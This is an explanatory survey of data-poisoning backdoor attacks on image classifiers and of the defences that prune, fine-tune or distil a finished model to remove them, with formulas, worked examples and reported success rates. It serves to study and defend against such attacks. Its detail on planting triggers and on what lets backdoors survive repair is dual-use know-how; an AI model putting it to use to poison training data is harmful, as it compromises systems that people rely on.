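# Poison-only backdoor attacks and their survival under model reconstruction defences

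## Backdoors planted through data, and who controls training

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour learned in training that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its owner expects. Backdoors were first demonstrated in 2017, and most research since then has dealt with image classifiers. In a poison-only attack, the adversary plants the backdoor by altering part of the training data, but the victim writes the training code, runs it and keeps the weights. An owner who suspects a backdoor can use a model reconstruction defence, which changes the finished network through further training or by removing some of its neurons, to try to remove the backdoor while keeping the useful skill. Attackers who control training can make backdoors harder to remove in this way. *A general approach to enhance the survivability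 of backdoor attacks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) left open whether attackers who control only data can do the same.

### A ten-class example

CIFAR-10, a common benchmark in this literature, has 50,000 small labelled training photographs, 5,000 for each of ten classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds and so on). In an example attack on a classifier trained on these images, the trigger is a patch of a few pixels in the bottom right corner, and the target class is "aeroplane". The attacker adds the patch to some training images from the other classes, relabels them as aeroplanes, and returns them to the training set. The victim then trains on all 50,000 images.

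The patch is the only feature of the altered images that predicts their new label, so the network learns to rely on it. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes the result as a shortcut rule, which fits the poisoned samples from the trigger alone, whatever the picture shows. The network then classifies a bird with the patch as an aeroplane, but still recognises birds without it.

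The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered. It is a poor guide to how much of the target class is poisoned, so *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines a separate ratio for each class. The two measures can differ greatly, and both depend on whether the attack is dirty-label or clean-label. In a dirty-label attack, as above, the attacker poisons images from other classes and gives them the target label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct.

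| Poisoning rate | Altered images | Share of "aeroplane" images that are poisoned, dirty-label | The same, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 50% | 100% |
| 1% | 500 | 9.1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.0% | 1% |

In a balanced ten-class set, then, a clean-label attacker can poison at most 10% of the images. Many papers, including *IBD-PSC* (2024), also use a 10% rate for their dirty-label attacks. Much lower rates can work. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 poisoned samples to a face-recognition set of some 600,000 and succeeded on more than 90% of triggered inputs. This is a rate of roughly 0.008%, but a face dataset spreads its images over many people, so 50 images are a far larger share of one person's class.

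### The formal set-up

Write the clean training set as $D = \{(x_i, y_i)\}$ with $n$ images $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, and let $J$ be the set of indices that the attacker controls. Two functions define the attack: a generator $G$, which puts the trigger into an image, and a label rule $F$, which decides what label the altered image gets. The victim receives

$$(\tilde x_i, \tilde y_i) = \begin{cases} (G(x_i),\, F(x_i, y_i)) & \text{if } i \in J \\ (x_i,\, y_i) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

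The poisoning rate is $|J|/n$. For the corner patch, $G(x) = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m$, where $p$ contains the patch's pixel values, the mask $m$ is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The dirty-label rule labels every altered image as the target class $t$, while the clean-label rule keeps the original label $y_i$.

Call the altered samples the poisoned set $D^p$ and the remainder the benign set $D^b$. The victim looks for weights $\theta$ that make the network $f_\theta$ fit both:

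$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x,y)\in D^b} L(f_\theta(x), y) \; + \sum_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\in D^p} L(f_\theta(\tilde x), \tilde y).$$

$L$ is the ordinary classification loss, usually cross-entropy, and is the same in both terms. Guo and colleagues split the sum only for clarity. The victim's program computes one sum over one dataset, in which the poisoned part is unmarked. A poison-only attacker can therefore act only through $J$, $G$ and $F$, and any effect they want inside the network must arise as a by-product of this minimisation. An attacker who controls training can add another term to the loss, as Zhao and colleagues do.

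Backdoor attacks are evaluated by benign accuracy (BA), the share of clean test images that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. For example, *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) reports a BA of 94.15% and an ASR of 99.55% on CIFAR-10, so an owner who measures only accuracy has no reason to worry about such a model.

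Definitions of ASR differ on whether to count images that already belong to the target class. Guo and colleagues exclude them, since a patched aeroplane classified as an aeroplane is not evidence of a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines ASR over the whole test distribution. With ten balanced classes, a good classifier with no backdoor would then score about 10%. An ASR of 99% under Guo and colleagues' definition would rise only to 99.1%, but an ASR of 5% after a defence would rise to 14.5%.

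The term "poison-only" also omits the attacker's need for some access to inputs at inference, since someone has to present the trigger to the deployed model. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that other kinds of data poisoning do not require this access.

### Three levels of access

*BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023), a software toolbox, sorts attacks by whether the adversary can change the training samples, the whole training process, or the model itself. *IBD-PSC* and *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (2022) use the same division. Other surveys, including *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), focus on attackers who poison data and attackers who run the training. Guo and colleagues set aside direct edits of the weights as inflexible and of limited interest.

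An attacker who controls only data can leave poisoned images on the internet for someone to scrape, or contribute them to a shared dataset. Chen and colleagues considered an insider on a company's data-collection team who slips a few dozen samples into the training set of a face-recognition badge system. The attacker chooses the images, the trigger and perhaps the labels, but can't observe training or correct the poison if the network doesn't learn the backdoor.

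Papers make different assumptions about how much this attacker knows. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. Guo and colleagues allow the attacker to know the architecture, the loss and the training settings, but not to change them. Qi and colleagues require that the attacker control only a small share of the data and that the victim train from scratch. Two poison-only attacks can differ widely in plausibility, because one may depend on a good guess about the victim's architecture.

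The defender is in the strongest position when they train a model themselves on a third party's dataset. In the scenarios that *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes, this user controls the data, the training schedule, the model and the inference pipeline.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) starts with a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and sends an architecture and a dataset to a cloud service. The service returns trained weights, and the user accepts the model if its accuracy on a held-out set is high enough. A malicious service sees the whole training process and can rewrite the loss, change the learning rate, revise the poisoned samples during training, and test the backdoor before returning the model. It can't change the architecture, because the user would notice.

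The user gets the finished model but no record of how it was made. They still have the data they sent, so Zhao and colleagues let the defender in this scenario use the clean dataset.

An attacker can backdoor a model by changing its weights directly. A person who uploads a model to a public repository can edit its weights after training or build in a small malicious subnetwork. Abbasi and colleagues also include in this category pre-trained image encoders that pass a backdoor on to every classifier built on them, and hardware faults that flip single bits of a model in memory. A defender who downloads such a model has its weights and inference pipeline but must find clean images elsewhere. If the model is available only through an online interface, the defender cannot alter it.

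Someone who downloads a backdoored model cannot tell from the model itself whether its publisher edited the weights, trained it with a malicious loss function, or trained it in good faith on a poisoned dataset. Li, Jiang and colleagues observe that an attack requiring little control over the model also works for an attacker with more control. As the attacker's control increases, the defender has fewer options. Poison-only attacks are therefore the hardest to carry out, since the attacker has the fewest options and the defender has the most.

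### The standard attacks

Seven attacks recur in the experiments on survival.

- In BadNets, Gu and colleagues stamp a fixed, visible patch on some images and relabel them.
- In Blend, Chen and colleagues mix a pattern into the image at low strength, so that it is hard to notice, and relabel the image.
- In the label-consistent attack (LC), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, keep every label correct and make the images themselves hard to classify, which pushes the network to rely on the trigger.
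- SSBA, the sample-specific backdoor attack, uses a neural network for steganography to hide a different invisible trigger in each image.
- In Adap-Blend, Qi and colleagues leave some triggered images with their true labels and train on weakened fragments of a blended trigger, in order to reduce latent separability, the degree to which poisoned and benign samples form separate clusters in the model's internal representation.
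- In the Input-aware attack, Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train a generator that makes a new trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image does not work on another.
- In WaNet, the same two researchers bend the image slightly and smoothly and add nothing to it.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, classes the first five as attacks that need only data, and Input-aware and WaNet as attacks that need control of training. Input-aware needs that control because its generator and classifier learn together, each adjusting to the other. The poisoned images therefore keep changing during training, and the published method cannot be supplied as a fixed set of files.

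WaNet is harder to classify because Nguyen and Tran give their attacker total control of training, while Li, Ya and colleagues list the attack as poison-only. The disagreement probably comes from WaNet's "noise mode", in which the network also trains on correctly labelled images with a different, random warp, so that it learns to react only to one particular warp. Noise mode can be seen as a change to training, but an attacker could also add such images to a dataset beforehand.

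In BadNets, Gu and colleagues allowed the attacker to change the training procedure in any way, including setting weights by hand. But they mainly poisoned the data, and *BackdoorBench* and *BackdoorBox* both list BadNets among the attacks that need only data. So an attack's category sometimes reflects what its inventors assumed rather than what the method needs. A survival figure for WaNet applies to attackers who control just the data only if the victim ran ordinary training on a fixed dataset.

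### Where a defender can act

Wu and colleagues divide defences by stage. Before training, a defender can search the dataset for poisoned samples and discard them. During training, they can replace the standard procedure with one that keeps suspicious samples from taking hold. Once the model is finished, they can test it for a backdoor or try to remove one. At inference, they can reject inputs that seem to carry a trigger, or clean them first. (Guo and colleagues use "data level" for this last stage and "training dataset level" for the search before training, which is easy to misread.)

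Model reconstruction removes a backdoor from the finished model. Li, Ya and colleagues call it model repairing, and the repairing methods in their toolbox all need access to the weights and a local set of benign samples. Some prune neurons or add new ones, and others retune the weights. The defender wants ASR close to zero with BA almost unchanged. A backdoor survives if ASR stays high after a defence that keeps BA within a stated limit. Defences applied after training have received the most attention. They make up 18 of the 32 in *BackdoorBench*, though a few of these only detect backdoors or filter data.

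Users who outsource training or download a model cannot intervene before or during training, but they can still reconstruct the model if they have its weights. Victims of data poisoning can also reconstruct their model, after any filtering they applied to the dataset. Reconstruction is therefore the only kind of repair that applies at all three levels of access.

Model reconstruction also resembles changes people make to models for other reasons. Guo and colleagues note that users fine-tune networks to fit new conditions and prune them to save computation, and a backdoor has to survive both even if nobody suspects it. In 2017, Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones, and the new model's accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

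## How reconstruction defences remove a backdoor

Zhao and colleagues trace model reconstruction defences back to two assumptions about backdoored networks. The first is that poisoned inputs produce different activations, the numbers that neurons output for a given input, from benign ones. If so, a defender can retrain the network until the unusual values disappear. Zhao and colleagues put fine-tuning, distillation and unlearning in this group. The second is that poisoned inputs use extra neurons in their decision path, the set of neurons that matters most for a given classification. If so, a defender can find the extra neurons and cut them out, and they put pruning in this group.

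A defender who fine-tunes a model does not need to measure its activations, while one who uses Fine-Pruning, an early pruning defence, chooses which neurons to remove by their activation values. Both approaches assume that the backdoor can be separated from the model's useful skill. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) states this assumption directly. It divides a model's parameters into a clean part $\theta_c$ and a backdoor part $\theta_b$, and notes that the two may overlap. A defender can delete parameters that lie only in $\theta_b$ without reducing accuracy, but deleting any in the overlap reduces it.

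The defender's set of clean images is commonly only 1% or 5% of the training set (500 or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10). The defender doesn't know the trigger or the target class, and may not know whether the model has a backdoor.

### Fine-tuning

In plain fine-tuning, the defender keeps training the whole model on the clean images with the ordinary loss. These images never contain the trigger, and neural networks tend to forget what they are no longer trained to do.

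Fine-tuning on clean images can leave a backdoor largely intact because the model has little left to learn from them. Zhu, Wei and colleagues, in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-tuned a model with a Blend backdoor on 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs (passes through the data). ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. The model already classified the clean images well, so the loss was near its minimum and each update was tiny. The weights of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer barely changed, and those of the neurons most involved in the backdoor changed no more than the rest.

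One remedy is to fine-tune at a higher learning rate. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) found that a high learning rate makes a model forget the trigger, while a low one preserves its accuracy. Their "super-fine-tuning" repeatedly raises the learning rate from a base value to a high maximum and back, and lowers that maximum after about ten epochs. This cut Blend's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 8.2% and left accuracy at 93.7%. However, their defender has a clean copy of the model's training set, which is more data than defenders usually have. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) fine-tuned on only 500 images. Doubling the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered Blend's ASR from 47% to 10%, but raised the average loss of accuracy across six attacks from 3.5 to 7 points.

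Super-fine-tuning may also leave a trace of the backdoor. When Sha and colleagues retrained a repaired BadNets model on poisoned data, its ASR returned to 93.5% within two epochs, whereas a clean model took seven epochs to reach a similar level. They also found that the same backdoor was easy to restore after every other defence they tried.

Zhu and colleagues' own defence, FT-SAM, gives larger updates to the neurons that are most likely to carry the backdoor. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss:

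$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|T_\theta^{-1}\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon), \qquad T_\theta = \mathrm{diag}(|\theta_1|, \dots, |\theta_d|).$$

Here $L$ is the average loss on the clean images, $\epsilon$ is a temporary change to the weights, and $\rho$ limits its size. At each step, the defender finds the change that raises the loss most, approximately $\rho\, T_\theta^2 \nabla L / \|T_\theta \nabla L\|_2$. They then compute the gradient at the altered weights and use it to update the original weights. The altered model fits the clean images less well, so this gradient is much larger than in plain fine-tuning.

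The matrix $T_\theta$ lets large weights change more than small ones. Zhu and colleagues chose it because, across ten attacks, the neurons whose activations changed most when the trigger appeared also tended to have the largest weights. On the Blend model, FT-SAM reduced ASR to 4.91% and kept BA at 92.44%. BA fell more on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, where the average dropped from 56.35% to 52.18%. If $\rho$ is too small, part of the backdoor can remain.

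Feature shift tuning (FST), introduced in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023), divides the network into a feature extractor $\phi(\theta; x)$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final linear classifier with weights $w$, which turns those numbers into class scores. When few training images are poisoned, the features of triggered images lie among those of the target class. Retraining only the classifier, known as linear probing, can't separate the two groups, and plain fine-tuning moves the features too little.

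Min and colleagues first tried replacing the classifier with random weights, freezing it, and training only the extractor, so that the features had to rearrange themselves around the new classifier. At low poisoning rates this left an average ASR of 15%, but cost nearly three points of accuracy. When they let the new classifier train as well, accuracy recovered but average ASR stayed at 53%, because the features of triggered images still overlapped with those of the target class. FST also trains both parts from a random classifier, but adds a penalty for returning to the old one:

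$$\min_{\theta, w} \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(w^\top \phi(\theta; x),\, y)\big] + \alpha \langle w, w^{\text{old}} \rangle \quad \text{subject to } \|w\|_2 = \|w^{\text{old}}\|_2.$$

The inner product $\langle w, w^{\text{old}} \rangle$ is large when the new classifier points in the same direction as the backdoored one, so the penalty pushes the two apart, and the extractor must change its features to suit the new classifier. The constraint on length stops the optimiser from making the penalty ever more negative by lengthening $w$. It also reduces the amount of data needed, and FST still worked with 50 clean images. The defender adjusts $\alpha$ to balance accuracy against backdoor removal.

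### Pruning

Most of these experiments use convolutional networks, in which defenders prune channels. A channel, often called a neuron in the papers, is the output of one filter as it slides across the image.

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on Gu and colleagues' observation that triggered inputs activate neurons that are otherwise dormant. The defender runs clean images through the network, records each neuron's average activation, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. After each removal, the defender measures accuracy on the clean images and stops when it falls below a preset limit.

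For example, suppose a classifier tells birds from aeroplanes and has four neurons in its last layer. Its aeroplane score is the sum of neurons B and C, and its bird score is neuron D. Half the clean images are birds and half are aeroplanes, and the trigger is meant to make the model classify a bird as an aeroplane. The last two columns show two versions of the model, which behave identically on clean images.

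| Neuron | Clean birds | Clean aeroplanes | Mean on clean images | Triggered birds, backdoor has its own neuron | Triggered birds, backdoor shares a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| D | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When the backdoor has its own neuron, a triggered bird scores 5.0 for aeroplane and 3.0 for bird, so the attack succeeds. The defender removes A first, which changes nothing, and then B. The triggered bird now scores 0 for aeroplane and 3.0 for bird, so the backdoor is gone, and the model still classifies every clean image correctly. When the defender also removes C, clean aeroplanes score 0 for aeroplane and 0.2 for bird, and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. The defender therefore puts C back and stops.

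When the backdoor shares C with the aeroplane class, a bird image with the trigger scores 5.1 for aeroplane. Removing A and B lowers this only to 5.0, which is still higher than the bird score of 3.0. Removing C would disable the backdoor but also make the model misclassify every aeroplane, so a defender who insists on accuracy has to keep C, which leaves the backdoor working.

The shared version breaks only the second assumption. The first still holds because C's activation is 5.0 on triggered birds and never more than 2.0 on clean images. To keep activation values normal as well, an attacker would have to lower C to 2.0. The triggered bird would then score 2.1 for aeroplane and 3.0 for bird, so the model would classify it as a bird unless the trigger also lowered D to about 0.2. With both changes, the triggered bird would produce the same activations as an aeroplane, and no change to this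 layer or the ones after it could make the model distinguish them.

Liu and colleagues saw a similar progression in real networks. Pruning first removed neurons that had no effect, then those that carried the backdoor, and finally those that carried the intended task. They had to remove 68% to 82% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer before the backdoors failed. Stopping once accuracy had dropped by more than 4% left an ASR of 0% for a face recogniser, 13% for a speech recogniser and 35% for a traffic-sign detector. They then built an attack that concentrates the clean and backdoor behaviour on the same neurons. This attack, which requires control of training, evaded pruning, so they followed pruning with fine-tuning on clean images, a combination called Fine-Pruning.

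In later experiments, most of Fine-Pruning's effect appears to come from fine-tuning. When Zhu and colleagues pruned a BadNets model without fine-tuning it, accuracy fell by about nine points and ASR stayed at 97%. Fine-tuning the pruned model lowered ASR to under 1%, but fine-tuning the unpruned model also brought it below 2%. On one clean-label attack, ASR was 79% after Fine-Pruning and 11% after fine-tuning alone.

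To find neurons that are easy to disturb, Wu and Wang's adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by factors slightly above or below 1, chosen to raise the loss on clean images most. Under disturbances of the same size, backdoored models made more errors than a benign model and mostly predicted the target class, even though no image contained the trigger. Their explanation is that a backdoor neuron is inactive on clean images, but a small change to its weights can activate it.

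To find these neurons, ANP gives every neuron a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[ \alpha L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\, \xi \in [-\epsilon, \epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta) \odot w,\, (1+\xi) \odot b\big) \Big],$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the disturbances. The first term keeps the model accurate and the second makes it stable. All masks start at 1. The defender alternates between finding a damaging disturbance and adjusting the masks to reduce the total loss, then removes the neurons whose masks end below a threshold. A ResNet-18 network has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 of these masks, so a few hundred images are enough to fit them.

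Using ANP with 500 clean images, Wu and Wang brought ASR below 4% for all six attacks they tried and reduced accuracy by an average of 1.5 points. Others have had less consistent results. For SIG, an attack whose trigger is a faint pattern of stripes, Wu and Wang report an ASR of 0.28% after ANP, while Zhu and colleagues report 97.24%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the right pruning threshold differs between attacks, and a defender has no triggered images to help choose it. Li, Lyu and colleagues found that ANP fails against attacks that shape a model's internal features during training.

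*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) introduced channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP), which needs no images. The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ is the smallest $K$ for which $|g(x) - g(x')| \le K \|x - x'\|$ for all inputs, so it measures how strongly a small change in input can affect the output. A trigger is a small change that has a large effect, which suggests that some channels amplify it. CLP computes an upper bound on each channel's Lipschitz constant directly from the weights and removes the channels whose bound is abnormally high. This took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. CLP has one setting, $u$, and lower values prune more channels, but a defender without clean images can't measure how much accuracy the pruning loses. *BadCLIP* (2023), an attack on the image-and-text model CLIP, reports that no setting of $u$ both removed its backdoor and kept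 accuracy high.

Li, Lyu and colleagues' reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) first damages the model on purpose. The defender trains it to get the clean images wrong, by maximising the loss, until its accuracy is close to chance:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;\theta), y)\big].$$

This mostly erases the clean skill, because the images contain no trigger through which to reach the backdoor. The damaged model tends to assign every image to the target class, so the defender also learns which class that is. They then restore accuracy, but may only scale whole filters by a mask:

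$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;\, m \odot \hat\theta), y)\big].$$

The restriction matters because a defender who could change every weight would reverse the damage without learning anything about the backdoor. Li, Lyu and colleagues explain that the network cannot restore all its clean weights, so it reuses backdoor neurons to make up the loss, and the masks on their filters drop towards zero in the process. A simpler explanation may be that filters pushing every image towards the target class hinder recovery. Either way, the defender removes the filters with the lowest masks from the original, undamaged model. In one BadNets model, removing 41 neurons reduced ASR from 100% to 0.20%.

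Fine-tuning a pruned model can bring the backdoor back. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models they had pruned with ANP, the attack success rate rose from 16% to 35% for SSBA and from 26% to 63% for an attack that hides its trigger in the low frequencies of the image. Some of the backdoor had evidently survived in the neurons that ANP kept.

### Distillation

*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), or NAD, repairs a model by training it to imitate another. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on the clean images and calls it the teacher. They then fine-tune the original, the student, with an extra term in the loss:

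$$L(f_{\text{student}}(x), y) + \beta \sum_{l} d\big(A^l_{\text{student}}(x),\, A^l_{\text{teacher}}(x)\big).$$

$A^l$ is the attention map of layer $l$, which shows where in the image the layer responds most strongly, and $d$ measures the difference between two maps. The idea is that fine-tuning has already weakened the teacher's response to the trigger, and that matching the teacher's attention maps at every layer will weaken the student's response further.

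The student therefore depends on the teacher, which is made by plain fine-tuning of the same backdoored model. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, point out that if the teacher's backdoor still works, the student can acquire it by copying the teacher's representations. Zhu and colleagues found that NAD and plain fine-tuning succeed and fail on much the same attacks, although NAD left a lower ASR on average (24% against 39%). Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, attribute part of the remaining ASR to NAD comparing each attention map only with its counterpart. They also match the relations among different maps, which removed more of the backdoor, but their student still learns from a teacher.

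### Unlearning a reconstructed trigger

A defender who knew the trigger could add it to clean images, keep the correct labels, and train the model to ignore it. Neural Cleanse tries to recover the trigger from the model. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any clean image to that class. The target class should need an unusually small patch, because the attacker has already trained the model to associate the trigger with it. The defender converts the patch sizes into an anomaly index and suspects a backdoor in any class whose index is above 2. They then fine-tune the model on clean images with the reconstructed patch added and the correct labels kept.

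This works best when the real trigger is a small patch. Lukas and Kerschbaum note that a reflection across the whole image can be hard to see but changes many pixels, so its size does not stand out. The search can also settle on a pattern that the attacker never planted. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and Kerschbaum found one that moved images into the aeroplane class because it resembled an aeroplane. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, Neural Cleanse left accuracy and ASR unchanged for three of ten attacks, including WaNet and SSBA, presumably because it found no suspicious class and so did not modify the model.

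In BTI-DBF, a later method, the defender starts instead by isolating the features that the model uses for benign images, then searches for a trigger that leaves those features unchanged and changes the rest.

In I-BAU, the defender looks for a single disturbance, limited in size, that raises the loss most when added to every clean image, and then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the disturbed images correctly. This requires neither a target class nor a realistic trigger. Repeating the two steps gives a min-max problem like the one in FT-SAM, except that the disturbance is in the image instead of the weights. The defender assumes that a model which resists the worst disturbance of this kind will also resist the real trigger. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, I-BAU removed most backdoors, with an average ASR of 5.7%, but accuracy fell by three points. On Tiny ImageNet,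 it left an average ASR of 61%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger images make the worst disturbance harder to find.

Lukas and Kerschbaum address the false triggers by repairing the model before they search. The repaired model is similar enough to the original to share most of its ordinary weaknesses, such as classifying anything aeroplane-shaped as an aeroplane, but only the original should respond to the planted trigger. Lukas and Kerschbaum therefore look for a pattern that makes the original model assign images to the suspected class while the repaired model still classifies them correctly.

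### Moving the latent space

Lukas and Kerschbaum make that repair with Pivotal Tuning, a method first developed for image generators. The defender copies the poisoned model, freezes the original as a reference point (the pivot), and trains the copy on the clean images. The goal is to keep the copy's weights close to the pivot's while making its latent space, the internal representation from which it classifies, as different as possible from the pivot's.

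Write $C_i$ for the average latent representation of the clean images of class $i$ in the frozen model, and $\hat C_i$ for the same average in the copy. The term that changes the latent space is

$$S = \sum_{i<j} \Big[ \cos\big(C_i - C_j,\; \hat C_i - \hat C_j\big) + \cos\big(\hat C_i,\, \hat C_j\big) \Big],$$

and the full loss, with $\tilde\theta$ for the frozen weights and $\theta^*$ for the trainable ones, is

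$$L_{\text{CE}}(\theta^*) + \lambda_S\, S + \lambda_P \|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|_2.$$

The first cosine in $S$ is high when the direction from one class to another is the same in both models, so reducing it rotates the whole arrangement of classes. The second cosine separates the classes within the copy. $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, which keeps the copy accurate. Training moves clean images to new positions, but it uses no triggered images, so Lukas and Kerschbaum expect those to stay where they were. The triggered images are then farther from the target class, and the trigger no longer moves an image into that class.

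NAD makes the student's representation similar to the teacher's, whereas Pivotal Tuning makes the copy's representation differ from the pivot's while keeping their weights close. Keeping the weights close seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that plain fine-tuning fails because the weights hardly move. Both can hold if the direction of the weight change matters more than its size, because a small, well-chosen change can rearrange the latent space.

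Lukas and Kerschbaum justify the weight term by arguing that a poison-only attacker controls what the model learns but not how its parameters encode it, so a clean model with similar parameters probably exists. An attacker who controls training can prevent this, for instance by confining the backdoor to a small subset of the weights, which a repair would then have to change a great deal. Against the data-poisoning attacks they surveyed, Pivotal Tuning needed 1% of CIFAR-10 or 2.5% of ImageNet as clean data and reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points.

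### Repelling the target class

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas and applies them to the model's logits, the scores it gives each class before converting them into probabilities. A trigger succeeds only if it makes the target class's logit the highest, whatever it does inside the network. If the defender widens the gap that the trigger has to close, the same trigger may no longer be strong enough.

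The defender first identifies the target class $c$ with the unlearning step from RNP: they train a copy of the model to get clean images wrong and see which class it falls back on. The main training phase then combines three losses, in which $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$ and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero:

$$L_{\text{SCE}} = \mathbf{1}\{y \ne c\}\, L(f_\theta(x), y)$$

$$L_{\text{DSC}} = \mathbf{1}\{y \ne c\} \big(z_c - \max_{j \ne c} z_j + m_1\big)_+$$

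$$L_{\text{CM}} = \big(\max_{j \ne y} z_j - z_y + m_2\big)_+$$

$L_{\text{SCE}}$ is the ordinary training loss with the target class left out, so that the repair does not strengthen that class. For every image from another class, $L_{\text{DSC}}$ pushes the target class's score at least $m_1$ below the highest other score. If the target class is aeroplane and $m_1 = 3$, a clean bird image that scores 6 for bird and 4 for aeroplane still incurs a loss of 1, although the model classifies it correctly. $L_{\text{CM}}$ applies only when the correct class leads by less than $m_2$, and keeps the boundaries between the other classes stable.

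This phase damages the model's recognition of the target class, and may continue until it is no better than chance. A second phase restores it. The defender compares the final layer's weights for class $c$ before and after the first phase, cuts the connections from the features whose weights changed most, and fine-tunes on clean images from all classes. The defender keeps these connections at zero during fine-tuning so that it can't rebuild the backdoor through them. Fine-tuning did rebuild the backdoor in the models that Zhu and colleagues had pruned with ANP.

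The margin accounts for much of the effect. In one test, ordinary fine-tuning left a BadNets backdoor with an ASR of 93%. Adding $L_{\text{DSC}}$ with a margin of 1 lowered the ASR to 70%, and a margin of 10 lowered it to 5%. All three losses together brought it below 1%. Across nine conventional attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 96.8% to 0.5%, while accuracy fell by half a point. The nine included DFST, an attack on the model's internal features, against which Fine-Pruning and RNP both left an ASR of about 100%. The poisoning rate was 10% by default, and Yang and colleagues planted the backdoors in models they had already trained on clean data.

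Conditional backdoors, which older defences were not designed for, stay dormant in the published model and become active only after the user compresses it by pruning it or rounding its weights to fewer bits (quantisation). A defender who repairs the model before compressing it therefore finds little abnormal behaviour to correct. Fine-Pruning left an ASR above 80% for two of the three conditional attacks tested. Logit-margin repulsion left an average ASR of 0.7%, probably because compression shifts the logits too little to close the wider gap between them.

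The method still depends on the backdoor's features differing somewhat from those of the target class. If triggered birds produced the same features as real aeroplanes, as they do at the end of the four-neuron example, the second phase would restore the backdoor as it retrained the model to recognise aeroplanes.

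## How survival is measured

A defender can remove any backdoor by resetting the network's weights to random values, but this reduces both ASR and accuracy to chance. Lukas and Kerschbaum point this out, and treat the outcome of a defence as a curve of ASR against accuracy instead of a single ASR. Most reconstruction defences have a setting that moves the model along this curve, such as the learning rate in fine-tuning or the threshold in pruning. The same backdoor can therefore look fragile or durable, depending on the setting the researcher chooses.

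To compare points on the curve, Lukas and Kerschbaum subtract ASR from accuracy. A backdoored model with 95% accuracy and an ASR of 100% scores −0.05. A reset ten-class network that guesses at random scores 0, and a repaired model with 93% accuracy and an ASR of 3% scores 0.90. The subtraction weights a percentage point of accuracy and a percentage point of ASR equally. A model with 85% accuracy and no backdoor scores the same as one with 95% accuracy and an ASR of 10%, but the owner of a face-recognition badge system would probably not consider these equal. Lukas and Kerschbaum leave the trade-off to the defender, but they need a fixed limit for their experiments.

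### Accuracy budgets

In those experiments, Lukas and Kerschbaum stop a defence once it lowers the model's accuracy by more than 2 percentage points, from 95% to below 93%, and call the model repaired if its ASR is 5% or less. They write that they know of no other defence paper that states a limit on accuracy loss. Zhao and colleagues allow a loss of 10 points and describe this as the usual limit, citing three earlier papers. Both claims seem too strong, because one of those three, Liu and colleagues' Fine-Pruning paper, used a limit of 4%.

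On a classifier with 95% accuracy, a loss of 2 points raises the error rate from 5% to 7%, while a loss of 10 points triples it to 15%, which many owners would reject. But a tight limit on accuracy loss also helps the attacker, because it rules out the harshest repairs.

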